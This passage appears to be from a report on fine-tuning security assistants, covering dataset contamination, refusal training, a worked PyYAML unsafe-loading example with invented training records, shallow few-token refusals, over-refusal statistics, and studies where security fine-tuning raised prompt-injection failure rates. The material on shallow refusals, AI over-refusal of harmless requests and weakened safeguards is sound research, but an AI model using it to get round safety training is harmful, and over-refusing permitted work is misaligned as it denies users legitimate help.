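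*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a method in which a stronger teacher model reads the policy and writes the answers, and a weaker model learns to imitate them. Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts, so whoever builds the dataset also has to decide which teacher to use.

The technique has practical drawbacks. If the chain of thought mentions "the instructions above", the trained model may learn to cite instructions that do not exist, so developers need to look for such phrases. If the policy changes, they need to generate new records and retrain the model. They also cannot read the learned rules in the model's weights, so they can only test whether the model applies them.

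OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained in this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. These results do not show how much the deleted policy contributed, because OpenAI followed SFT with RL, again using a grading model that was given the policy, and because o1 reasons before it answers, which GPT-4o does not.

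### Duplicates and leaked test questions

Generated datasets often contain repeated examples, which gives those examples more influence than the developer intended. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates in pretraining text. They removed near-duplicates from 1.21 billion tokens of web text about security, which left 0.23 billion. A model trained on the remaining text did better on security questions than one trained on an equally large sample with the duplicates left in.

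Overlap between training data and test questions makes a model look better than it is. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe searching for such overlap while preparing an open security assistant at Cisco. They found 83% of the questions from one part of CTIBench, a test of knowledge about security threats, word for word in the Primus reasoning dataset. Yu and colleagues had disclosed that they built the dataset from CTIBench, and they left CTIBench out when they tested the model trained on it. Developers who reuse the data without checking its origin could easily get inflated CTIBench scores.

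Exact matching misses paraphrases, so developers also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Security questions share so much vocabulary that this method can raise many false alarms. When Weerawardhena and colleagues compared a general training dataset, Tülu 3, with a security test called CyberMetric, embeddings flagged 28% of the test questions. After a language model checked the matches, only 0.6% remained flagged. The RedSage developers chose a high similarity threshold of 0.9 and removed 0.31% of their training data.

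When a dataset includes refusals, a filter that removes near-duplicates can delete examples that help the model learn which requests to answer and which to refuse. For example, "Find the flaw in this code and fix it" and "Find the flaw in this code and exploit it" are nearly identical but may require opposite responses. Developers can avoid losing either one by checking for duplicates only among requests with the same label.

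### The mix of security help, refusals and general data

Weerawardhena and colleagues at Cisco deliberately used little security data in post-training their assistant, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. They cite evidence that teaching new facts during fine-tuning can encourage hallucinations, so they used SFT mainly to teach the model to follow instructions. For knowledge, they relied on the pretraining of its base model, which Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) had trained further on security text, as described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. Weerawardhena and colleagues estimated that security prompts made up only 1.4% of Tülu 3 and 0.2% of OpenOrca, both large general datasets.

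RedSage combines 266,180 security conversations with general instruction data. One language model planned how to turn each piece of source material into a conversation, and another wrote the conversations. The sources include security frameworks, software tool manuals, penetration-testing reports and collections of attack techniques. About 15% of the security conversations (38,870) cover offensive skills. Primus is far smaller, with 496 security examples and 339 general ones.

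Comparisons between the finished models do not show which mix is best. In Suryanto and colleagues' tests, RedSage averaged 81.3% on public security benchmarks and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct 75.4%. However, Qwen3-8B, a general model from the family on which RedSage is based, scored 75.7% without this security training, so some of RedSage's lead may come from its starting model. Cisco has also since developed a reasoning version of its model, which beats the earlier assistant on eight of ten security tests, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026).

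The projects have more in common when it comes to refusals.

| Project | Refusals in the security data | What the developers left out | Safety test after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberPal.AI | None described | Documents reserved for testing | None reported |
| CyberPal 2.0 | None described | Offensive capabilities, by their account | None in the main results |
| Primus | No such category | Answers that a judge found unhelpful | General safety probes, with unclear results |
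| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | None described, and no dedicated safety training | Large amounts of security data | 92% safe on harmful prompts |
| RedSage | None described | Conversations resembling test questions | None in the main results |

Some of these projects added general data that may contain refusals, but the developers do not describe choosing any for security. Cisco's figure of 92% comes from 400 prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on many subjects. The figure rose to 99% when the researchers added LlamaGuard, a separate filter. The test did not measure false refusals.

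The Primus results are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues tested their model with Garak, a toolkit that probes models for weaknesses, and concluded that the model did not differ significantly from the original Llama. But the malware generation score rose from 14% to 29%, and they do not state whether a higher score is safer.

The missing refusals matter more if a developer starts from a base model, which has had only pretraining. Levi and colleagues found that training on SecKnowledge 2.0 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on three tests by 15 points when they started from the base version and by 6 points when they started from the instruction-tuned version. But a base model hasn't had the training that normally teaches refusals, so the new dataset has to supply them. Experiments with the CyberLLMInstruct dataset suggest that a finished assistant may also lose its refusals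 when it is fine-tuned.

None of these projects gives a tested proportion of refusals for a security assistant. A developer would have to try several proportions and measure both harmful compliance and false refusals for each.

### A worked example: unsafe YAML loading

YAML is a text format that programs often use for their settings. PyYAML, a widely used Python library for reading YAML, has several loaders. The safe loader creates only plain data, such as numbers, text and lists. The unsafe loader can also create any Python object the file describes, which an attacker can use to run code. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists loading untrusted files this way as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data".

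The following five records are invented, as is the short policy behind them:

> Help users explain, find, fix and test for vulnerabilities in code they provide. Do not write a working exploit or help attack a live system. When declining, offer the closest defensive help.

Three of the records concern this function:

```python
import yaml

def load_settings(text):
    return yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)
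```

In the explanation record, a user asks why it is dangerous to load a stranger's YAML file in Python. The answer to imitate is:

> Some PyYAML loaders can create almost any Python object that a file describes, so someone who controls the file may be able to run code with your program's permissions. `yaml.safe_load` is the better choice for files you don't trust because it accepts only plain data.

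This record teaches the model to explain what an attacker could do, which a user needs to know to take the warning seriously. The answer does not show how to write a malicious file.

For the code review, the user supplies the function, says the text comes from files that customers upload, and asks whether the function is ready for release.

> No, `UnsafeLoader` lets an uploaded file create Python objects, so a customer may be able to run code on your server. I recommend fixing this before release and checking whether the program loads YAML anywhere else.

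The aim is to teach the model to consider who controls the input. The same line of code would be less urgent to fix if it read only a file the developer had written.

The fix record asks for a repair that keeps ordinary settings working. Its answer contains a replacement function and a warning:

```python
def load_settings(text):
    return yaml.safe_load(text)
```

> Files that contain Python-specific tags will no longer load. If you have any, convert them to plain YAML first.

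A program's owner may be tempted to undo a repair that unexpectedly breaks it, so a good answer warns about possible breakage. Before accepting this record, a reviewer should run the new function on an ordinary settings file.

A regression test checks that a repaired fault has not returned. In this record, the user asks for one that fails with the old function and passes with the new one:

```python
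import pytest
import yaml
from settings import load_settings

def test_rejects_python_objects():
    with pytest.raises(yaml.constructor.ConstructorError):
        load_settings("size: !!python/tuple [1, 2]")
```

> The test file specifies a tuple, a harmless Python list that cannot change. The old function creates the tuple, while the new one raises an error.

The record teaches the model to verify a repair with harmless input instead of an exploit.

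In the last record, the user names an online shop, suspects that its live website loads YAML unsafely, and asks for a file that would give access to the server.

> I can't help you break into that site. If you think it has this flaw, I can help you write a report to its security team without testing it on their server. If you run the site, I can help you find and replace unsafe loaders in its code.

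All the other requests about this vulnerability in the training data should get full help. This record covers the same subject but asks for a different action, which discourages the model from treating the word "YAML" or "vulnerability" as the reason to help or refuse. The answer also offers an alternative, so a user with an honest concern has something to do next.

For a reasoning model, the developer could generate this answer using OpenAI's method. The record would then include a chain of thought such as "The user wants access to a live site. I can help with reports and repairs, but I shouldn't help attack live systems, so I'll decline and offer those." The developer would delete the policy before training.

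Two reviewers might label the regression test differently. One could see it as a routine part of repairing code, while the other could object that it has to contain input the vulnerable function accepts, and that an intruder could use similar input to check whether a program is vulnerable. The first reviewer has the better case, since this input is harmless and the test runs on the user's own code. If the user had asked for a test that ran a command through the old function, the answer would be a proof of concept, which the policy as written would forbid. The developers could prevent the disagreement by adding a sentence to the policy: "Tests may use harmless input to show that a vulnerability is present, but must not run commands through it."

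## What a model learns by imitating refusals and explanations

In ordinary SFT, a written policy affects the model only through the example answers that developers write to follow it. Training makes those answers more likely, one token at a time, but doesn't test whether the model has learned the rule behind them. A model can therefore learn to refuse the right requests based on something other than that rule.

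### The loss for a short refusal

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the example answer. Let *p* be the request and *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ the tokens of the answer. The loss for one record is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of those tokens:

*L* = −log *P*(*r*₁ | *p*) − log *P*(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) − … − log *P*(*r*ₙ | *p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁)

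*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) gives the same formula, averaged over the dataset. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.00.

The table works through the refusal "I can't help with that." The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

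| Token | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| can't | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| with | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | | **7.36** | | **0.33** |

Training raises the probability of the whole refusal sentence from about 0.06% to 72%. The first two tokens account for 87% of the fall in the loss. A pretrained model rarely starts an answer with "I can't", but once those words are there, it can already predict the likely continuation from ordinary English. The first tokens therefore mostly determine whether the model refuses.

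Training also pushes hardest on those tokens. The push on a token's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, is 1 minus the token's probability. At the start of training, the push is 0.96 for "I" and 0.05 for the full stop.

### What the loss leaves out

The formula contains a request and an answer, but not the reason the developer chose that answer. Suppose a record pairs a request to break into a named shop's server with a refusal. The loss falls by the same amount whether the model learns to predict the refusal from the lack of permission, the live target or the word "shop".

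The records also lack the user's intent, except where the request reveals it. Suppose 10 records contain the same request, which the developers refused seven times and answered three times based on who was asking. If the model refuses with probability *q*, its average loss on that decision is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The model therefore learns to refuse about 70% of the time, regardless of who asks. Disagreement among the experts who label the data has the same effect.

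The loss also does not reflect how bad an error would be. In the repair from the YAML example, a model might write `unsafe_load` where the record has `safe_load`, which would leave the customer's server open to attack. If the model gave the correct token the same probability in both cases, this error would add no more to the loss than writing "a few" for "some".

Developers can give some training records more weight than others. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the loss on refusals by a number *α* between 0 and 1, and the loss on ordinary answers by 1 − *α*. This sets the weight of refusals as a group, but it gives a missed refusal of a ransomware request the same weight as a missed refusal of a request for help with a minor prank.

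### How a model learns to refuse a word

If 100 requests in a dataset contain the word "exploit" and the developers have refused 90 of them, the word alone predicts refusal with probability 0.9. A model that uses only this word can reduce its average loss on the decision to refuse to 0.33, so learning what the other 10 requests have in common would reduce the loss only a little further.

Now the developers add 80 requests that contain the word and receive full answers, such as how to spot an exploit in a server's logs or which patch stops a known one. The word now appears in 90 refused requests and 90 answered ones, so a request containing it has a 0.5 probability of being refused. The lowest average loss the model can reach from the word alone rises to 0.69, and the total loss over all requests with the word rises from about 33 to 125. To reduce it, the model must use other features, such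 as what the user wants it to produce and whose system is involved.

Balancing one word does not remove every shortcut. If only a tenth of all requests in the dataset are refused, a word still predicts refusal when half the requests containing it are refused. The additions can also create a new shortcut. If all 80 begin with "Explain", the model may learn to answer any request that begins that way. It is safer to add requests that share most of their wording with the refused ones but ask for a different action. This matters for security assistants because *Defensive Refusal Bias* found an association between defenders' vocabulary and refusals.

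Xue and colleagues demonstrated the effect with real training data, though not security data. They started with a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, and trained it to refuse a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rewrote the same requests, removing only the harmful aim. For instance, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally and securely.

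The model refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before the training and all of them afterwards. Adding ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset, helped only a little. With four-fifths of the weight on the ordinary data, the model still refused 71% of the rewrites. It refused 45% when GPT-4o had reworded them until they no longer closely resembled the originals.

Xue and colleagues then replaced the general-purpose Alpaca data, about 22,000 examples, with 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests. Refusals of school arithmetic problems fell from 96% to 1%. Refusals on a test of harmless requests that look harmful fell from almost 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% before any safety training. The model also became less safe, with harmful compliance on one test rising from 1.4% to 8%. These figures are approximate because the researchers detected refusals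 by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but the smaller dataset still prevented more false refusals than Alpaca did.

### Compounding errors

During SFT, the model learns to predict each token from the earlier text of the example answer, but after training it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it misidentifies a vulnerability in its first sentence, it may then write a careful fix for the wrong vulnerability.

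Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's mistakes can compound over the course of a task. An imitator that errs with probability *ε* in the situations its teacher encountered can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes on average over *T* steps, a bound that grows with the square of the task's length (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

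The square follows from a rough argument. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most about *ε*. After that mistake, the imitator may be in a situation its teacher never faced, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and lead to at most *T* mistakes, so the average number of mistakes is at most about *T* × *ε* × *T*. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, this bound is one mistake in an answer of 100 tokens and 100 mistakes in an answer of 1,000. If mistakes did not compound, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

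Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached, and the developers add those corrections to the dataset and train again. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a computer planner could supply the corrections. For a security assistant, somebody would have to read the model's half-finished explanations and continue them correctly, which is much more expensive.

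Later theory is more favourable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the log loss, the kind that SFT uses. They assumed that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between expert and imitator is then at most roughly

*R* log *N* / *n*,

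where *R* is the greatest total reward for a task, *N* the number of candidate models and *n* the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear separately, although the earlier analysis multiplied the bound by it. The gap can still grow with length if longer tasks carry more reward. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse. Foster and colleagues found much the same for text generation, though less clearly.

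The assumption that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert is demanding. A small model probably can't reproduce the answers of a security expert who ran the code and looked up the vulnerability before writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines what happens when the assumption fails. Error can then grow with length again, and in the worst case there is little hope that an efficient change to the method would help much. Practitioners still treat compounding error as a real weakness of SFT, and *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as especially troublesome in long tasks. It should therefore matter more for a long explanation of a vulnerability than for a two-sentence refusal.

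### The claim that fine-tuning teaches style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

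Only 13 of the examples rejected a request fully or in part, but the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can learn the form of a refusal from very few examples without reliably learning when to refuse. This is a serious limitation because intent is often implicit in security requests.

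Later researchers accepted part of the hypothesis but objected to its vagueness. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the early studies showed how far superficial methods could go but did not measure how much of what a model learns is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no precise meaning in the original claim, so supporters and critics were often arguing about different things. It offers a new definition based on task complexity.

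The evidence from open security models is inconclusive. Cisco's developers followed a similar idea, relying on pretraining for security knowledge and using SFT mainly to teach instruction-following. IBM's researchers raised their models' scores on public security tests by fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of pairs. This seems to count against a strict version of the hypothesis, though some of the gain could come from learning how to answer test questions.

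### Refusals a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared pretrained models with the assistants built from them on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then gave pretrained models with no safety training the first words of a refusal. The figures are the percentages of answers that a judge considered harmful.

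| Pretrained model | No words supplied | "I apologize, but I cannot" supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

Starting the replies of models that had not yet had safety training with five words of refusal made them almost as safe as the finished assistants. The models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing do not usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by changing little more than the opening of a reply.

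Qi and colleagues measured how far each assistant's predictions differed from those of its pretrained version at successive points in a harmful answer. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Fine-tuning therefore did much less to stop a harmful answer once those tokens had been written.

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mainly affects the start of an answer because of how people write the examples. People naturally refuse at once instead of writing half of a harmful answer and then stopping, so the model never sees how to recover from a bad start. This is a safety-relevant case of the difficulty Ross and Bagnell described. Qi and colleagues argue that RL does not automatically correct it, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the bad starts that would be penalised. When they added training examples in which a harmful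 answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, the effect of the training extended further into the answer.

Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from the training method and is not a fixed property of language models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers get longer. This signal is easy to read only at certain tokens, chiefly those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The internal activity can therefore contain information about harm even when the model's next words don't reflect it.

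*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training examples in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. It measured how strongly the training suppressed unsafe text at each token position. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with the standard order and 9.0 with a staged one. A developer who wants deeper refusals can therefore change the examples or their order, and a 2026 assistant's refusals need not be as shallow as Llama 2's.

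### Training on reasons without the refusal phrase

If the first tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, the wording of a refusal could affect which requests it refuses. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by keeping the harmful requests the same and varying only the structure of the answers. A typical refusal in a training dataset combines a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that" with a rationale that explains the objection.

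The experiment used four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B), each fine-tuned on 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 safety examples. A larger Llama model rewrote the safety answers into several versions. In one version the rationale named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), and in another it was generic ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal").

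Kim and Kim tested the models on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, XSTest-Safe and OKTest. XSTest-Safe includes questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?" They also used two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered, so a good model would score high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

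| Refusals in the training data | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Generic rationale only | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only, original wording | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
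| Request-specific rationale only | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The usual structure, with the statement first and the rationale after it, gave the most false refusals. Moving the statement to the end helped, removing it helped more, and naming the requested action in the rationale helped most. The other three models showed broadly the same pattern. They answered 37% to 49% of the XSTest-Safe prompts with the usual structure and 72% to 83% with request-specific rationales.

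Harmful compliance rose slightly. Llama's rate on MaliciousInstruct went from 2% to 6% without the statement. The largest rise was Mistral's, from 0% with the usual structure to 8% with request-specific rationales. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, both models complied with only 1% of MaliciousInstruct under request-specific rationales, so the size of the increase depends partly on the judge. On four further tests, which included prompts designed to bypass refusals, dropping the statement did not consistently reduce safety.

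Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Switching Llama from the usual structure to the rationale alone raised its score on the harmless XSTest-Safe prompts by 32 percentage points and lowered its score on MaliciousInstruct by 4 points. If a harmful answer does 100 times as much damage as a useful answer does good, the switch is worthwhile as long as less than about 7% of requests are harmful. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful for a security assistant.

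### Why the opening phrase matters

Kim and Kim ruled out several simpler explanations, including that answers with only a rationale worked better because they were longer than bare statements and gave the model more text to learn from. To test this, they cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the two kinds of answer about the same length. Llama then answered 74% of the XSTest-Safe prompts, slightly more than with the full rationales.

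A fixed opening made the model answer fewer harmless prompts even when the opening contained no refusal. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of them. Replacing the usual statement with 15 differently worded ones raised the figure from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% without any statement. Repetition therefore explains part of the problem, since the model can easily learn to associate an identical opening with superficial features of the requests.

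In another experiment, Kim and Kim used training data similar to the invented dataset with "exploit". They chose five words and made five versions of the data. In each version, they added the refusal statement only to answers to requests that contained one of the words, about 51 of the 256. They then asked Llama 50 harmless questions containing each word. The table shows how many it answered.

| Word | No statements in training | Statements attached to that word |
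|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% |

The model became less willing to answer harmless questions that contained the chosen word. The effect extended to other words too, as answers to questions about money fell to 42% when the statements went with any of the other four words. Some of the changes were small, and the fall for "kill" was only three questions out of 50.

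Measurements of first-token entropy fit this account. Entropy describes how spread out a model's predictions are, and it is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. On harmful prompts, Llama's average first-token entropy was 0.04 after training with statements, so the model was nearly certain how to begin before it had written anything about the request. After training with rationales alone, the average was 1.11. On harmless XSTest-Safe prompts, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84 respectively.

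Kim and Kim also removed the words of each prompt one at a time to find which most affected the first token. For the model trained only on rationales, the most influential word mattered to the meaning in 78 of 79 harmless prompts. For the model trained on both rationales and statements, this was true of only seven prompts, and in 48 the most influential word merely sounded risky.

When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of XSTest-Safe prompts that Llama answered fell from 48% to 16% after training on bare refusal statements, but stayed at about 70% after training on rationales. The pattern also held for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A developer who responds to harmful compliance by adding thousands of short, identical refusals may therefore make the model refuse many more safe requests.

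These experiments provide little direct evidence about security, because the safety data covered general harms such as violence and fraud. The judge for harmless prompts also counted an answer that included a warning as a refusal, which would penalise some good security answers, since these often need to warn the user. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the XSTest-Safe prompts, more than any other version of the model in the main comparison. A full training process can therefore reduce false refusals in other ways.

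The findings still suggest changing the YAML record about the online shop. Its answer begins, "I can't help you break into that site." Without this stock opening, the answer could begin, "Using such a file on the shop's server without the owner's permission would be an attack," and then make the same defensive offers. This names the action and the objection to it, though a user might not realise at once that the assistant has declined. A developer could add a clear refusal at the end, but in Kim and Kim's tests that reduced the benefit.

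### Reflection before the refusal

In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a short reflection on the request before the refusal statement. Their dataset had 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests with refusals. They used either the model being trained or GPT-4 to write reflections, and only for the harmful requests. The model learned to produce the reflection and then the answer for these requests, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, but the reflections did not quote a safety policy.

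The researchers fine-tuned 15 pretrained models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of the XSTest-Safe prompts after ordinary SFT and 96% after training with GPT-4's reflections. It complied with 1% of a set of malicious instructions in both cases, and with 3% after training with its own reflections. GPT-4's reflections also reduced false refusals more than the model's own did, so the quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to matter.

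Si and colleagues varied the share of refusals in Llama-2-7B's training data that came with a reflection, then asked the model how to kill a Python process. With no reflections in the data, the model refused to help with "illegal or harmful activities". With reflections in half the refusals, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting it. With reflections in all the refusals, it described the request as a programming operation, then explained how to stop the process. The model had learned to reflect and then help, even though every reflection in the training data had led to a refusal.

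The 96% is not directly comparable with Kim and Kim's 71% or 80%, because the models and scoring methods differed. In both approaches, the model no longer begins its refusals with a stock phrase. In one it writes about the request first, and in the other it writes only about the request and its risks.

Researchers disagree about whether asking a finished model to reason works as well as training it on reasoning. Si and colleagues found that a prompt asking for an explanation first raised the share of XSTest-Safe prompts that Llama-3-8B answered from 86% to 94%. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts and found almost no improvement in the models they had trained with refusal statements. The models may explain the difference, since Si and colleagues prompted finished assistants, while Kim and Kim's models had learned from only 1,280 examples. A developer who builds a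 security assistant from a base model would do better to include reasoning in the training examples than to rely on asking for it later.

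## Experiments in which security training data weakened refusals

Fine-tuning a finished assistant may weaken its existing refusals. Researchers have measured this effect after fine-tuning on descriptions of attacks, and also after fine-tuning on medical questions, school mathematics and ordinary code. Some of the loss measured after security training would therefore probably have happened with any subject, which makes it harder to tell how much the security content caused.

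### CyberLLMInstruct

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) present a dataset of 54,928 instruction-response pairs about cybersecurity. They gathered material from capture-the-flag challenges, academic papers, industry reports and CVE databases, filtered it, and arranged it into pairs based on realistic situations. The table shows the breakdown by subject from their 2025 follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*.

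| Subject | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Malware | 35% |
| Phishing and other ways of deceiving people | 25% |
| Denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding) | 10% |
| Man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties) | 10% |
| Zero-day exploits (for vulnerabilities that have no fix yet) | 8% |
| Password attacks | 6% |
| Attacks on internet-connected devices | 3% |
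| Injection attacks (slipping commands into a program's input) | 3% |

The researchers call the data pseudo-malicious, meaning that it describes attacks in words or pseudo-code (an outline of a program that a computer cannot run) and contains no working harmful code. The two papers describe its contents differently. The abstract of *CyberLLMInstruct* mentions malware analysis and phishing simulations, which sound like a defender's work. The latest version of the follow-up describes the same data as step-by-step accounts of how to carry out malicious actions, including creating malware.

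An answer without code can still be harmful, and many written policies would forbid clear instructions for an attack. Developers who reuse the dataset should also check its records, because published solutions to capture-the-flag challenges often include working exploits. Other records, such as those based on CVE entries, may be ordinary explanations that any policy would allow. ElZemity and colleagues plan to test which kinds of record weaken refusals but have not yet done so.

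In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned seven open models on cybersecurity data, from Phi 3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to Llama 2 (70 billion). They then tested the models against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in products built on language models. Every model became less safe against every type of attack tested. One type was prompt injection, in which crafted input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting it fell from 0.95 to 0.15, on a scale where higher is safer.

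The tuned models also did well on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, with a top score of 92.50%. ElZemity and colleagues describe the combination of strong performance and weaker safety as a trade-off. Showing a trade-off would take evidence that developers cannot keep the knowledge without losing the safety, because the same training could raise one score and lower the other without either change requiring the other.

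### Repeating the test with different tools

In the follow-up, the researchers trained four models on the same dataset: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. Each model went through the data three times in batches of 16, for about 10,300 updates to its weights. The researchers replaced their earlier test software, DeepEval, with Garak, the toolkit that Trend Micro's researchers used on Primus. At the time, Garak covered seven of the ten OWASP categories, with 14,395 tests in total.

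The table shows Mistral 7B's failure rates, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a copy of the model trained on a reworded version of the dataset.

| Category | Tests | Original model | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 370 | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
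| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Excessive agency | 60 | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 1,180 | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
| Misinformation | 3,910 | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed almost the same pattern, and fine-tuning raised failure rates by 40 to 64 percentage points across the models and categories. ElZemity and colleagues call this an independent validation of their first study. The new results make it unlikely that the loss was an artifact of DeepEval, but both studies had the same researchers and training data, so a peculiarity of the dataset would affect both.

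### What the failure rates measure

Mistral's 68.7% failure rate is for prompt-injection tests, which include attempts to override the model's instructions and make it produce hateful statements about humanity. A model that fails these tests is easier to manipulate, which matters for any product built on it. But the tests do not include requests for help breaking into a computer, so the rate does not measure how often Mistral writes exploits when asked.

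The researchers put requests for malware, which are the closest to this report's subject, under data and model poisoning. That category also contains tests for toxic language, and the published rate combines the two, so it doesn't show how often the tuned models agreed to write malware.

Some of the other tests have little to do with refusal:

- The misinformation tests check whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, and whether it goes along with false statements.
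- The tests for sensitive information include asking a model to fill in missing words from the Harry Potter books and from newspaper articles.
- The tests for embedding weaknesses include questions about prime numbers.

A model that has become worse at arithmetic could therefore look less secure. This doesn't fully explain the results, since failure rates rose in every category, including one with many requests for malicious help. But the results are evidence of both general damage to the models and weaker refusals, and the studies do not separate the two.

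They also do not measure false refusals, so a model that refused everything would do very well on many of these tests.

### Rewording the training records

To reduce the damage, the researchers rewrote every pair in the dataset. They kept the technical content and added a warning about misuse and its ethical implications, a statement of legal limits and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders could use the information. For example, if an answer listed the stages of a phishing campaign, the new version would keep the list and add a statement that running such a campaign is illegal and an explanation of how a company's email team could use the list to recognise one.

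The researchers used a language model for the rewriting and checked the results by hand for consistency and completeness. Many commercial models refused on safety grounds. The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, but these either refused or were impractical to run at the necessary scale. They chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because it had fewer safeguards and because they could run it on their own machines, without sending copyrighted material to another company.

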